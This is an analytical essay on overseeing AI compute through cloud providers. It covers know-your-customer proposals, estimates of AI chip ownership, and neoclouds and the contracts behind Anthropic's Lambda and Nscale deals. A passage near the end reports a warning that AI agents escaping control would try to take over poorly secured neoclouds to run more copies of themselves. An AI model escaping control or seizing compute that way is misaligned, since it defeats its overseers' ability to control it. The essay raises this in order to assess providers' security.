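# Monitoring AI compute through cloud providers as neoclouds, national clusters and lab-built data centers multiply

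## Why cloud providers were proposed as a control point for AI

In 2023 and 2024, a group of researchers around the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, argued that governments should enlist cloud providers, the companies that rent out computing power, in regulating the most powerful AI systems, much as they enlist banks against money laundering. Developing such a system takes tens of thousands of specialized chips working together for weeks or months, and most developers rent those chips instead of buying them. The provider knows whom it is billing and for how many chips, and it can switch the chips off.

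### Chips, buildings and the companies around them

Compute means either the processing capacity of AI chips or the amount of calculation a task uses. That amount is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each roughly one addition or multiplication. An AI chip is a processor that performs enormous numbers of these operations in parallel. Nvidia's H100 was the leading AI chip when the proposals came out.

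Training, in which a model learns from a large body of data, requires a long, concentrated run on a cluster of linked chips. Inference is the use of the finished model. One answer takes very little compute compared with a training run, but there are so many answers that inference already used most AI compute by early 2024, as Sastry, Heim and colleagues argued in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). They also gave the basic reason for regulating AI through its hardware, which is that chips are physical objects, while anyone can copy an algorithm or a trained model. A large cluster is hard to hide, its operator can keep people off it, a regulator can count what is in it, and only a few firms in the world can make the parts.

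The chips sit in data centers, industrial buildings that supply power, cooling, network connections and guards. *Compute at Scale* (Pilz and Heim, 2023) distinguishes three things that the word "cloud" often lumps together: the building, the hardware inside it, and the use of that hardware. A bank that runs its own servers in its basement has all three. In a colocation data center, a landlord provides the building and the tenants bring their own machines. A cloud company rents out the use of its hardware over the internet, and that hardware may be in the company's own building or a landlord's.

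A start-up might train its model on chips that one company operates, a second owns and a third houses as landlord. The operator matters most for oversight because it runs the chips day to day and can cut off their use. In 2023 the distinction between these roles had fairly little practical importance. Pilz and Heim had the impression that large AI clusters were mostly in data centers belonging to the company that owned the hardware, though they had heard that Microsoft often used landlords when it expanded into new regions.

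A hyperscaler is one of the largest data-center companies, such as Microsoft with its Azure cloud. Sources differ on which companies belong to the group. Sastry and colleagues had three cloud companies in mind (Amazon, Microsoft and Google), while Pilz and Heim's examples also included IBM and Alibaba. The five American companies usually counted are Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. A neocloud, such as CoreWeave, is a cloud company whose main business is renting out AI chips.

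Sovereign compute means AI data centers that a state funds, sponsors or designates in order to have capacity under national control. The European Union's AI Factories are one example. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that EuroHPC, a body that pools publicly owned supercomputers across member states, gained the power in 2024 to use that capacity for AI training and offer it to European users. Sastry and colleagues note that "sovereign" can mean either that capacity is located in a country or that it is both located and owned there. A lab-built data center is one that an AI developer builds, or that partners build for its use, such as the Colossus site in Memphis, Tennessee, which Elon Musk's company xAI built to train its own models.

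### The know-your-customer proposal of 2023

The proposal grew out of a gap in US export controls. In October 2022 the United States barred selling Chinese organizations the chips most useful for AI, but Chinese companies could still rent the same chips through the cloud with no formal oversight. By mid-2023, members of Congress had introduced a bill to forbid that.

In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) argued that a blanket ban would be a mistake because it would push Chinese customers towards suppliers the United States could not monitor. Renting out chips also allows more control than selling them, since a provider can monitor how much a customer uses and end access at any time, which a seller cannot do once a chip is abroad. They wanted the government to use this control, including over domestic developers, because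 an American company could just as well develop a dangerous model.

The proposal borrowed from banking's know-your-customer (KYC) rules, which require a business to establish who a customer is and who controls it before serving it. American banks must identify their customers and those customers' ultimate owners, examine risky customers more closely, monitor them all over time, and report suspicious activity. Under the proposal, a compute provider would do roughly the same for anyone renting compute on the scale required for a frontier model, one at or beyond the leading edge of current capabilities. The provider would collect registration papers, the names of directors and owners, and a broad statement of purpose, check them against government registries, and report any customer that fitted a government-defined high-risk profile.

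Everyone else would notice nothing, because the duty would start only at a threshold. Egan and Heim suggested setting it at first around the compute behind the leading models of the day, such as GPT-4, and revising it regularly. A provider can estimate where a customer stands without reading any code or data, because cloud companies bill by the chip-hour:

total FLOP ≈ number of chips × seconds of use × peak FLOP per second per chip × utilization

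Utilization is the fraction of their peak speed that the chips reach in practice. The provider would set warnings for itself at, for example, 50% and 80% of the threshold. Egan and Heim expected few borderline cases, because training a frontier model costs so much more than ordinary AI work that customers would fall either far below the threshold or well above it. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) reports that the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, objected in 2024 that KYC for clouds conflicts with privacy rules. The proposal's best answer is its high threshold, which limits the scheme to the very largest customers and so covers companies and hardly any private individuals.

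Egan and Heim acknowledged that banking is an awkward precedent in some ways. Regulators did not enforce the American reporting rules from 1972 to 1985, and compliance was poor until a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston. Once banks did report transactions above $10,000, customers began evading the rule by splitting large sums into smaller ones, a practice called structuring. Egan and Heim also cited an estimate that American financial institutions spent $40.7 billion on compliance in 2022. They expected their own scheme to be cheap by comparison because it would touch "a small number of customers for a small number of US compute providers", and they named Microsoft, Google, Nvidia, Amazon and Oracle as the providers. Microsoft had itself called for such a scheme. Egan and Heim considered this goodwill useful but warned that the government would need outside expertise to avoid capture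 by the industry.

### Four roles for a compute provider

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes a broader role for compute providers than checking identities. It defines a compute provider as any firm that makes compute available for AI development or deployment. It places providers between AI developers and regulators, and compares them to airlines, which have to keep passenger records, check identities and sometimes refuse boarding.

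The provider would act as a securer, protecting its customers' models from theft. Thieves would most want the weights, the numbers that training produces and that make up the finished model. Providers already employ guards, keep firmware up to date and strictly separate customers' work for commercial reasons, and these measures also help protect the weights. Heim and colleagues thought the usual measures were good enough against opportunists but almost certainly inadequate against state-backed hackers, so they wanted higher standards for any provider that hosts frontier work.

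As a record keeper, a cloud provider would record who used how much compute, and when. If an AI system caused a financial loss and nobody admitted to building it, records of who rented the cluster would let investigators trace it to a real company. This was the easiest role to fill, since providers already collect most of this information to bill their customers. A provider could also keep the details to itself until a regulator or a court had legal grounds to ask for them, rather than constantly sending data to the state.

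A cloud provider acting as a verifier would check what customers say about their use of compute. Heim and colleagues considered a hypothetical rule requiring developers to notify the government before training a model above a set amount of compute. If a customer claimed to be training several small models, each below the threshold, the provider would compare that claim with how the customer was actually using the chips and flag any mismatch. The provider could also require proof of notification before granting access to the cluster. Heim and colleagues judged that providers could probably tell large-scale training from inference and estimate the compute involved, but could not answer more detailed questions, such as which data went into the model, without looking at the customer's code and data.

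Finally, as an enforcer, the provider acts on the result. It declines to rent to a developer that a regulator has refused a license, or pauses a run already under way until the approvals arrive. Cloud companies routinely cut off accounts, but in 2024 they could not shut down only one model in an account without the same intrusive inspection.

### The assumption about numbers

The proposal to oversee AI through cloud providers assumes that they are a chokepoint, with few enough companies hosting large AI workloads for a regulator to monitor. Heim and colleagues compared the cloud industry with finance, noting that there were far fewer providers able to host frontier work than there were banks.

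The scale of the work made that plausible. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, since revoked, set a reporting threshold for training runs at 10^26 operations, and Heim and colleagues calculated that a customer would need around 60,000 H100s for 90 days to get there, at 34% utilization. (Going by Nvidia's rated 16-bit speed for the chip, I get closer to 40,000, but the order of magnitude is the same.)

 

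Pilz and Heim estimated that a typical new data center in 2023 could house about 16,000 of them, so even the lower number would fill more than two. The market also looked concentrated. Amazon, Microsoft and Google held about two-thirds of the world's cloud business, and most leading AI developers belonged to or partnered with one of the three. But that share covers the whole cloud business, including websites, storage and office software, so it is weak evidence of who had the AI chips.

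Having few providers keeps costs down and also makes cheating harder. A developer might try the AI version of structuring, splitting one training run among several providers so that each sees only a harmless-looking piece. To counter this, Heim and colleagues proposed setting the threshold just above the compute used to train the largest existing models. A markedly better model needs about ten times as much compute, so a developer trying to stay under the threshold everywhere would have to spread the run over more than ten providers, each with a great many spare chips, without any of them noticing.

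Splitting a training run among several cloud providers to avoid detection is difficult partly because training across separate sites is slower and harder to organize than training in one cluster. It also requires enough capable providers. Five would be too few, but a developer could find enough among fifty if it were willing to accept the loss in performance. Providers could detect the split by sharing customer information, but according to both the 2023 and 2024 proposals, US antitrust law might prevent competitors from doing so.

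### In-house compute and other countries

Both proposals looked beyond large American clouds that serve outside customers. Egan and Heim left open whether the scheme should cover companies that use their own chips, and thought covering them would probably require new legal authority. Heim and colleagues argued that a technology company should not escape oversight by calling its usage internal. They recognized that when the provider and developer are the same firm, or close partners, both gain from a false report and there is no independent check. To address this, they suggested whistleblower schemes, direct inspections and perhaps licenses for the providers themselves. The regulator would then be supervising the AI company directly, without a useful intermediary.

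They also wrote that the scheme's success "hinges on its multilateral adoption". If the United States acted alone, customers could move their work to countries with laxer rules, and the riskiest customers would have the most reason to do so. Their model for cooperation was the Financial Action Task Force, the intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering. To encourage countries to join, the United States and its allies could sell the best chips only to those that did. They noted that India, Japan and the United Kingdom were exploring national compute, and worried that self-reliance would make such countries less interested in common rules.

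More recent papers question how much AI compute cloud providers' records cover. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) accepts that providers' existing data covers the core indicators a regulator would need, but says its main limitation is incompleteness, since each provider has only its own records, nobody combines them, and chips on a company's own premises don't appear at all. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports a broader objection, that people can run capable open-weight models (models whose weights anyone may download) outside the few large clouds. This is a serious problem for overseeing inference, but less so for monitoring frontier training, which still requires a large cluster.

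Smaller operators could also fill the four roles. When Heim and colleagues checked what information providers collect, their sample included CoreWeave, Lambda and FluidStack alongside Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and they found that much the same basic customer and billing records were available across the sample. New operators complicate monitoring mostly because they add more companies to find, more contracts between the chips and the customer, and more governments with a say. It is unclear whether a scheme designed for a few firms would still work with many.

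## Who owns the world's AI chips

The best public data suggest that the big cloud companies' share of AI compute is growing. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI development, estimates that five hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in the first quarter of 2024. Their share rose even though neoclouds also grew quickly. Epoch AI estimates that CoreWeave, the largest neocloud, went from 53,000 chips at the end of 2023 to about 520,000 two years later.

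### How Epoch counts the chips

Chip makers rarely disclose how many chips they sell, so Epoch AI estimates sales mainly by dividing their revenue by estimated prices. It then converts the totals into H100-equivalents by comparing each chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic with that of Nvidia's H100. Google's latest in-house AI chip, the TPUv7, is about 2.3 times as fast by this measure, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Peak speed is only a rough guide to usefulness, since chips also differ in memory and software. Epoch AI considers the conversion most accurate for training, the use that matters most here.

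Dividing the chips among their owners is easy for Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips, because through 2025 the companies that designed them kept nearly all of them. It is harder for Nvidia, which made most of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI starts with Nvidia's statements that about half of its data-center revenue comes from a few very large customers. It divides that half among individual companies using estimates from analysts at Bloomberg and the research firm Omdia, and compares the result with what each company spends on buildings and equipment. For example, analysts put Meta at about 11% of Nvidia's data-center revenue in 2024. Epoch raised this to about 13% for 2025, because at 11% Nvidia's chips would have been a shrinking part of Meta's spending during an AI boom.

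Revenue shares also need a small correction, because the largest buyers pay less. If hyperscalers make up a fraction *h* of the market and get a discount *d*, the number of chips they get per dollar, relative to the average buyer, is:

(1 − h × d) ÷ (1 − d)

Epoch raises the hyperscalers' chip counts by 3% to 6%, based on their having half the market and a discount of 5% to 10%.

Many of these inputs are uncertain, so Epoch AI uses Monte Carlo simulation, running the calculation thousands of times with the uncertain inputs drawn at random from a plausible range. It reports the median and the range that contains 90% of the results. For Google's TPUs, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) gives almost 4 million H100-equivalents, with a range of 3.1 to 4.5 million.

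The 71% comes without such a range, but simple arithmetic shows which errors would matter. If Google's TPU total were at the bottom of its range, the five companies' share would fall only to about 70%, because the world total would fall too. An error about who buys Nvidia's chips would change the share more. Epoch attributes around 60% of all Nvidia compute to the five, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) puts Nvidia's total sales at over 13 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. If the five owned 50% of that instead, their share of all AI compute would be closer to 65%.

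The 63% figure for early 2024 is the less reliable of the two because it depends on chips sold in 2022 and 2023, for which Epoch AI had to extend later analyst estimates backwards. Epoch's TPU data also starts only in 2023, so it omits Google's older chips and probably understates the hyperscalers' starting share. The eight-point rise may therefore be partly an artifact of the data, but a large fall in the hyperscalers' share before the end of 2025 looks very unlikely.

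### What the ownership data leave out

About 29% of the world's AI compute, or 5.8 million H100-equivalents, belongs to organizations other than the five hyperscalers. Epoch AI has estimates for CoreWeave, for xAI and for Chinese companies as a group. Subtracting these leaves about 3.4 million H100-equivalents, a sixth of the world total, with no real breakdown by owner. Tesla has disclosed 120,000 of them, and Epoch thinks neoclouds may own most of the rest.

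Some of that remainder is sovereign compute. What Nvidia calls "sovereign AI" made up around 15% of its data-center revenue in 2025. But governments mostly promote these projects and leave ownership to companies, many of which are neoclouds, so counting sovereign compute and neoclouds separately would count many of the same chips twice. Epoch AI also lists businesses that buy chips for their own use and research organizations such as the US national laboratories.

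Epoch AI left smuggled chips out of the first edition and added them as a separate category on 30 April 2026. It estimates that smugglers moved between 300,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents of Nvidia chips into mainland China in 2024 and 2025, compared with about 400,000 that Chinese customers had bought officially since 2022. The addition probably makes little difference to the hyperscalers' 71% share. Epoch's total comes from Nvidia's sales, so it would already have included these chips under some other owner, and most of them seem to have gone through server assemblers and smaller Asian cloud companies. Smuggling matters more for locating the chips outside that 71%, because up to 1.6 million H100-equivalents may be in a different country from their official buyers.

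The ownership data also don't include the chips' locations. A separate Epoch dataset of customs records gives national totals. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. The 72% is close to the hyperscalers' 71% only by coincidence, because American hyperscalers have data centers abroad and many chips in the United States belong to other companies. A regulator could not use either dataset to find out how much of Microsoft's compute, for example, is in Europe.

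Epoch AI mostly counts chips when their maker records the sale, which can be months before they are running. Of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, its *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 16 million were running if installation takes one quarter, and about 12 million if it takes two.

### Why other figures are in circulation

Epoch AI's estimate of American hyperscalers' share of the world's AI compute has appeared in several versions. Network World's *Google owns the most AI compute, and it built it its way* (2026) reported on 10 April that they owned "more than 60%". In a newsletter post, Epoch AI put the five companies' share at about two-thirds, up from around 60% at the start of 2024.

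Epoch AI's estimate of the five companies' share rose from 68% to 71% mainly because Epoch corrected a mistake on 15 April 2026. It had counted Oracle's Nvidia chips twice, once under Oracle and once in the "other" category. Removing the duplicates cut the total by about a million H100-equivalents, or 5%, from 21 million to 20 million, while the five companies' combined holding stayed at about 14.2 million. Epoch's launch post of 6 April now gives the share as "over 70%", so Epoch seems to have updated it since.

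One accounting error thus changed the result by more than a third of the rise Epoch AI reports for the whole period. Epoch has also revised the underlying sales data. In January 2026 it raised its estimate of Google's TPU compute by 36%, and in March it cut its estimate of the number of Amazon's Trainium2 chips from about 2.5 million to 1.4 million after Amazon published better information. The headline comparison ends with the last quarter of 2025 because Epoch had not finalized its data for early 2026.

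### How much each extra company adds

A regulator deciding whom to supervise needs to know how much compute it would cover by starting with the largest owners. Coverage share puts a number on this. If *s*₁ is the largest owner's share of all AI compute, *s*₂ the second largest's and so on, then a regulator that watches the *k* largest owners covers

C(k) = s₁ + s₂ + … + s_k

The table below gives Epoch AI's estimates for the five hyperscalers, CoreWeave and xAI at the end of 2025. The hyperscaler figures are as reported by Network World, and the other two come directly from Epoch AI. The shares assume a world total of 20 million H100-equivalents.

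| k | Owner | Millions of H100-equivalents | Share | C(k) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Google | 5.0 | 25% | 25% |
| 2 | Microsoft | just under 3.5 | 17% | 42% |
| 3 | Amazon | 2.5 | 13% | 55% |
| 4 | Meta | 2.25 | 11% | 66% |
| 5 | Oracle | just over 1.0 | 5% | 71% |
| 6 | CoreWeave | 0.85 | 4% | 75% |
| 7 | xAI | 0.55 | 3% | 78% |

Monitoring three companies would cover more than half of the world's AI compute. Companies after the first five add much less coverage, with CoreWeave and xAI together adding only seven percentage points.

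Epoch's data put limits on C(10), the share held by the ten largest owners, but don't give an exact figure. If no unlisted owner is bigger than xAI, the next three can add at most 3% each, so ten companies would hold no more than about 86%. Counting only Tesla, the one other owner of known size, gives a lower limit of about 79%. CoreWeave's place in the table is fairly secure, since it has cited an outside estimate that it was larger than the next 15 American and European neoclouds combined. The ranking below CoreWeave is less certain because Epoch groups all Chinese buyers together, with just over 5% of the total, and one of them could own more than xAI.

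Supervising five to seven companies is a very good start for a regulator that wants to know about most AI development. But if the regulator has to be sure that nobody is secretly training a dangerous model, the many smaller owners matter most, and covering 95% of AI compute would take many more companies than covering 75%.

### A smaller share of a much larger total

The share of AI compute outside the five hyperscalers fell between early 2024 and the end of 2025, but the amount grew greatly. At the end of 2025, 29% of the world's 20 million H100-equivalents, or 5.8 million, were outside the five.

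The total for early 2024 has to be worked out from later growth. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled during 2025, and that 2.7 times as much was added that year as in 2024. These estimates imply about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 and about 2.5 million by the end of March 2024. This agrees reasonably well with an older Epoch estimate, reported by The Decoder, that Nvidia alone had sold about 3 million since early 2022. Voronoi, a data graphics site, dates the Epoch data to mid-2024. The 37% of the stock outside the five was therefore about 0.9 million H100-equivalents in early 2024.

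A regulator that watched only the five hyperscalers would have gone from missing 0.9 million H100-equivalents to missing 5.8 million, even as its coverage improved from 63% to 71%. With that improvement in coverage, the number missed would rise if the world's total grew by more than 28%, and the total grew about eightfold. The number missed will probably rise again in 2026. Epoch expected the world's stock to roughly triple that year, so the five would need to own about 90% of it by December just to keep the number missed from rising.

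The absolute amount of compute outside the five matters for a fixed threshold. If a run of 10^26 operations takes 60,000 H100s, as Heim and colleagues estimated, that compute was equivalent to 15 clusters of that size in early 2024 and almost 100 at the end of 2025. Much of it is scattered among owners with far fewer chips than that, so these totals don't show how many owners could host such a run.

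If the threshold rises with the frontier, as both KYC proposals recommended, the unwatched compute outside the hyperscalers instead shrank by roughly half, measured in frontier-sized training runs. Epoch estimates that the largest training runs grow four- to fivefold a year, though it has little data on closed models after early 2025. At that rate, they grew by a factor of 11 to 17 over these 21 months, while the compute outside the hyperscalers grew by a factor of six. A regulator concerned only with the most advanced models is therefore in a better position than in 2024, but one concerned with a particular dangerous capability is in a worse position, because that capability stays dangerous after the frontier has moved on.

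### Who uses the chips

Epoch AI counts chips that an AI lab rents as the cloud company's, because it wants to show who controls the hardware. This is useful to a regulator that hopes to work through cloud providers, but it leaves OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading AI developers, barely visible in the ownership data.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (September 2026) added estimates of how much compute five leading labs were using at the end of 2025 for research, training and inference combined.

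| Lab | Median estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The estimate for OpenAI rests on better evidence than most. OpenAI disclosed that its data centers had 1.9 gigawatts of power capacity at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI converted this into chips using Nvidia's sales mix. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported cloud spending gave a very similar figure, 1.64 million. Anthropic's figure rests mainly on a leaked memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts. As a competitor, OpenAI had reasons to downplay Anthropic. For Google and Meta, the uncertainty is about how each company divides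 its chips between its AI lab and other uses.

The medians add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, or 38% of the compute in operation if 16 million were running. More than half of the world's AI compute was probably used for something other than frontier AI work at these five labs, such as choosing which posts and advertisements social media users see. A regulator that monitored every large customer equally would spend much of its time on companies using compute for these other purposes.

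Customer checks can cover only the compute that cloud companies rent out, and hyperscalers use much of theirs internally. Meta has no cloud division. Google says that about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, according to Epoch AI. Excluding Meta's chips and half of Google's leaves the five hyperscalers with about 9.5 million H100-equivalents, or 47% of the world total. The amount they rent out must be lower still, because Microsoft and Amazon also use some of their own chips. A know-your-customer rule alone would therefore reach less of the world's compute than the hyperscalers' 71% share suggests. The rest would need the direct supervision of in-house compute that Heim and colleagues proposed.

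Ownership can also be a misleading guide to which countries use the chips. Chinese companies own just over 5% of the world's AI compute by Epoch's main estimate, but this leaves out the chips they rent abroad, which American export rules generally allowed as of early 2026. If a Chinese developer trains a model on Oracle's chips outside China, those chips are counted in the hyperscalers' share rather than China's.

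It is sometimes unclear even which company is using a chip. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models on its own servers for its own customers, and Epoch AI thinks this could use up to a quarter as much compute as OpenAI's whole fleet. Epoch AI leaves this compute out of OpenAI's total because OpenAI didn't pay for the chips and couldn't have moved them to other work. It includes the equivalent compute in Anthropic's total because Anthropic pays for it.

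### What revenue figures can show

Before Epoch published its ownership data, estimates of how concentrated AI compute was had to rely mostly on company revenues. Amazon, Microsoft and Google hold two-thirds of the cloud market, which is close to Epoch's 71%, but the cloud figure covers more than AI and excludes Meta and Google's computing for its own use. Cloud revenue does show which company bills the customer, which ownership data can miss. Microsoft, for example, rents some compute from neoclouds and rents it out again to its own customers. Ownership data attribute those chips to the neoclouds, although Microsoft is the company that knows the customers.

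Figures for data-center capacity have a similar problem. Network World also reported an estimate by the market research firm Synergy Research Group that hyperscale operators have 48% of the world's data-center capacity and will have 67% by 2031. This supports the view that computing is becoming more concentrated, but Synergy counted every kind of data center, including the server rooms of ordinary businesses, and its group of hyperscale operators is broader than Epoch's five.

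Nvidia's sales are more useful because nearly all of its data-center business is AI. For most of 2025, it reported that large cloud providers accounted for about 50% of data-center revenue. Epoch AI takes this to mean Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, and estimates that adding Meta would bring the share to around 60%. That share is well below 71% because it leaves out the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves. A regulator that relied on Nvidia's sales alone would underestimate Google's compute in particular, because only about a quarter of it comes from Nvidia chips.

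Nvidia's figures, however, show changes earlier than Epoch's. Epoch's ownership share covers every chip sold since 2022, so it moves slowly, while Nvidia reports what customers bought in the last three months. In the quarter that ended in January 2026, the five hyperscalers, this time including Meta, made up only slightly over 50% of Nvidia's data-center revenue. Epoch put their share at 53% for that quarter, and Nvidia said its other customers had led the growth. This is the clearest sign in these data that the hyperscalers' share is eroding, but it covers only one quarter, and they could have been buying more chips they designed themselves instead.

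Those in-house chips can no longer be assumed to belong to hyperscalers either. In late 2025 and early 2026, Anthropic ordered $21 billion worth of TPUs to own outright from Broadcom, which helps Google design and produce them. Broadcom's chief executive spoke of one gigawatt for 2026, which Epoch estimates at about 600,000 chips, or 10% to 20% of that year's expected TPU production. At 2.3 H100-equivalents each, they would come to about 1.4 million H100-equivalents, more than Oracle held at the end of 2025.

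## GPU clouds and the chain of companies behind a rented cluster

Neoclouds probably own much of the AI compute that the five hyperscalers don't. There are many of them, and at least one reportedly won a $10 billion contract less than a year after it was founded. But their largest customers are mostly hyperscalers and AI labs that a regulator would already be watching. The chain of companies behind a cluster complicates monitoring more. Three or four companies can now sit between a building full of chips and the developer using them, and each may know only its direct supplier and customer.

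### How a neocloud gets started

Several neoclouds began in cryptocurrency. CoreWeave, the largest, started in 2017 as a mining company called Atlantic Crypto. According to Verdict's *Neoclouds*, it already had suitable chips and experience running them from mining, so it could switch to AI when the crypto market cooled.

A large cluster costs far more than a young company has, so CoreWeave signs the customer first and borrows against the contract. Its chief executive, Michael Intrator, told analysts in November 2026 that delayed-draw term loans "matched to specific customer contracts" would fund most of the remaining spending on signed orders, as Asianet Newsable's *CoreWeave Says Demand Is Outstripping Capacity* reported. The lender commits a sum in advance, the borrower draws on it in stages as it buys and installs the chips, and the customer's payments cover the debt. Some customers also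 pay early, and CoreWeave expected about $9 billion in prepayments and deposits within three months.

Most of the chips come from Nvidia, which has a lot of influence over which neoclouds grow. It decides who gets chips when they are scarce, and it owns stakes in some of its customers. In July 2026 it offered to support smaller clouds' borrowing in return for a share of their revenue, though Financial Express' *Anthropic’s $35 billion Lambda Deal* reports that it has since paused parts of that program.

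Neoclouds usually rent space in buildings owned by data-center landlords, and depend on them for power and network connections. But Parameter, an investment news site, reported in 2025 that CoreWeave was building its own site in Pennsylvania to rely less on landlords.

This borrowing probably helps oversight a little. A lender that lends billions of dollars against a contract will want to know who the customer is and whether it can pay, so a developer with something to hide would struggle to get a very large new cluster built for it. Short rentals of chips that are already running get much less scrutiny, and lenders are becoming more willing to finance them. In its results for the third quarter of 2026, CoreWeave (2026) announced a $2.6 billion loan facility, its first for shorter customer contracts.

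### Five neoclouds in late 2026

CoreWeave has been listed on the Nasdaq since March 2025. At the end of September 2026 it had more than 1.7 gigawatts of power in use, double the amount at the start of the year, and more than 4.6 gigawatts under contract. Epoch AI estimated that it had 850,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, when it was using roughly 0.85 gigawatts. At the same ratio of computing capacity to power, it would now have about 1.7 million, well above what Oracle owned at the end of 2025. The true number is probably higher, because newer chips do more work per watt.

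CoreWeave says nine of the ten leading model developers use its cloud. Its named customers include OpenAI, the model developer Cohere and the trading firm Jane Street. In 2025, Meta signed a six-year contract with CoreWeave worth up to $14.2 billion. More than 1.3 gigawatts of CoreWeave's contracted power is outside the United States, in countries including India, Indonesia and Spain.

Lambda is a private American company backed by Nvidia. It raised more than $1.5 billion in November 2025 and was in talks in August 2026 to raise up to $3 billion more at a valuation of at least $12 billion, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic seals US$35 billion cloud-computing deal with Nvidia-backed Lambda*. Its best-known customers are Microsoft and Anthropic.

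Nscale is a British company that Josh Payne founded in London in May 2024. He had earlier co-founded a company that built infrastructure for crypto mining. International Business Times' *Anthropic Strikes $45 Billion Deal With Nscale for AI Computing Power* reports that Nscale raised just over $4.9 billion in about a year. Its largest known project is the Monarch campus in West Virginia, and it has been preparing to list its shares in New York.

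Nebius, based in Amsterdam, came out of the breakup of the Russian internet company Yandex and is listed on Nasdaq. Its customers include Microsoft and Meta. Crusoe runs a cloud and also builds campuses for other companies, including the one in Abilene, Texas, where Oracle runs chips for OpenAI. Because Crusoe can be the operator at one site and only the developer at another, a regulator would have to classify it site by site.

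### How many providers there are

Counts of GPU cloud providers usually come from SemiAnalysis, a research firm that rents and tests GPU clusters. *ClusterMAX™ 2.0* (Nanos, Nishball and Shen, 2025) lists 209 providers as of November 2025, up from 169 in March 2025 and 124 in October 2024. That list includes hyperscalers, marketplaces and national projects, so the number of neoclouds is lower. Some of the growth may also come from more thorough counting. When the March 2025 edition came out, Blocks and Files' *CoreWeave tops new GPU cloud rankings from SemiAnalysis* gave its total as 131, not 169.

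Most of these providers are tiny. Nanos and colleagues reviewed 84 of them and estimated that those 84 cover 95% of the market by volume. The other 125 would then share the remaining 5%, an average of 0.04% each. Fewer than 84 companies matter, since CoreWeave and the hyperscalers are much larger than the rest. SemiAnalysis rated 37 of the 84 platinum, gold, silver or bronze, but it was grading quality, so a small company could do well.

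The 95% is SemiAnalysis's own figure, and it is unclear how SemiAnalysis counted marketplaces that rent out other companies' chips. Still, the figure suggests that a regulator would need to deal with a few dozen companies to cover nearly all rented AI compute, many more than the handful Egan and Heim had in mind in 2023.

The latest edition, *ClusterMAX 3.0* (Nanos, Harshe and Kruse, 2026), came out in September 2026 and raises particular concerns about security. Some of its findings had already prompted a public warning from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI. He wrote that neoclouds have limited cybersecurity and that AI agents that escape control would try to take one over to run more copies of themselves. If he is right, many neoclouds are poorly prepared to act as securers, a role Heim and colleagues gave to compute providers.

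### The two Anthropic deals

In late August 2026, newspapers reported that Anthropic, the developer of Claude, had committed about $80 billion to two neoclouds within a week. The first deal gives it 460 megawatts at Nscale's West Virginia campus for six years, for $45 billion. The site is to use Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips and come online in late 2027. The second is a $35 billion agreement with Lambda for a data center in Nueces County, Texas. *Anthropic signs $35B cloud deal with Nvidia-backed provider* (De Andres, 2026) puts that data center's capacity at about 350 megawatts.

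Both deals look real, although the reports rely on unnamed sources. Bloomberg first reported the Nscale deal, and Reuters backed it up. The Wall Street Journal first reported the Lambda deal, and Bloomberg and Reuters then each cited a person familiar with it (for Reuters, see CNA's *Anthropic signs US$35 billion cloud deal with Nvidia-backed Lambda, source says*, 2026). Anthropic declined to comment on the Lambda deal.

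The prices are also consistent. Nscale's price works out to about $16 million per megawatt per year. At that rate, $35 billion would pay for 350 megawatts for roughly six years, a common length for these contracts.

A second Nscale deal with Anthropic is much less certain. *Nscale, Anthropic In Talks For New $45 Billion AI Cloud Deal* (Slashdot, 2026) quotes a Reuters report of 19 October that the companies were discussing another contract of about the same size as the first. *Nscale, Anthropic Talks Point to Second $45bn Compute Deal* (Holloway, 2026) says the new contract would add to the first, which it values at $44.6 billion.

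The two signed deals total about 810 megawatts, more than half of the 1.4 gigawatts that Anthropic reportedly had at the end of 2025. But both sites were still under development when the reports came out, so the deals are better evidence of who will run Anthropic's chips in 2028 than of who runs them now.

### Who knows what in the Lambda deal

The Texas site shows how long the chain behind one cluster can be. Hut 8, a bitcoin miner that has moved into data centers, is putting up the building and will run it. Nvidia has signed a 15-year lease on it. Lambda is buying Nvidia chips to install there and will sell the computing power to Anthropic. Nvidia supplies Lambda's chips, is an investor in the company and holds the lease on the building Lambda will use.

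Hut 8 announced the lease in July but called its tenant only a "high-investment-grade company". Readers could not tell from the announcement that the chips would be Lambda's or that Anthropic would use them. Public accounts also differ on the size of the deal. Financial Express says the leases cover all of a planned 700-megawatt campus, while De Andres describes a lease on part of a one-gigawatt campus.

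The contracts are private, so the table below infers what each company would know, and what it could shut off, from its role.

| Company | Role | What it would know | What it could cut off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hut 8 | Builds and runs the building | Its tenant, and how much power the site draws | Power to the whole site |
| Nvidia | Holds the lease, sells the chips, part-owns Lambda | That Lambda uses the site, and how many chips it bought | Lambda's use of the building, if their agreement allows it |
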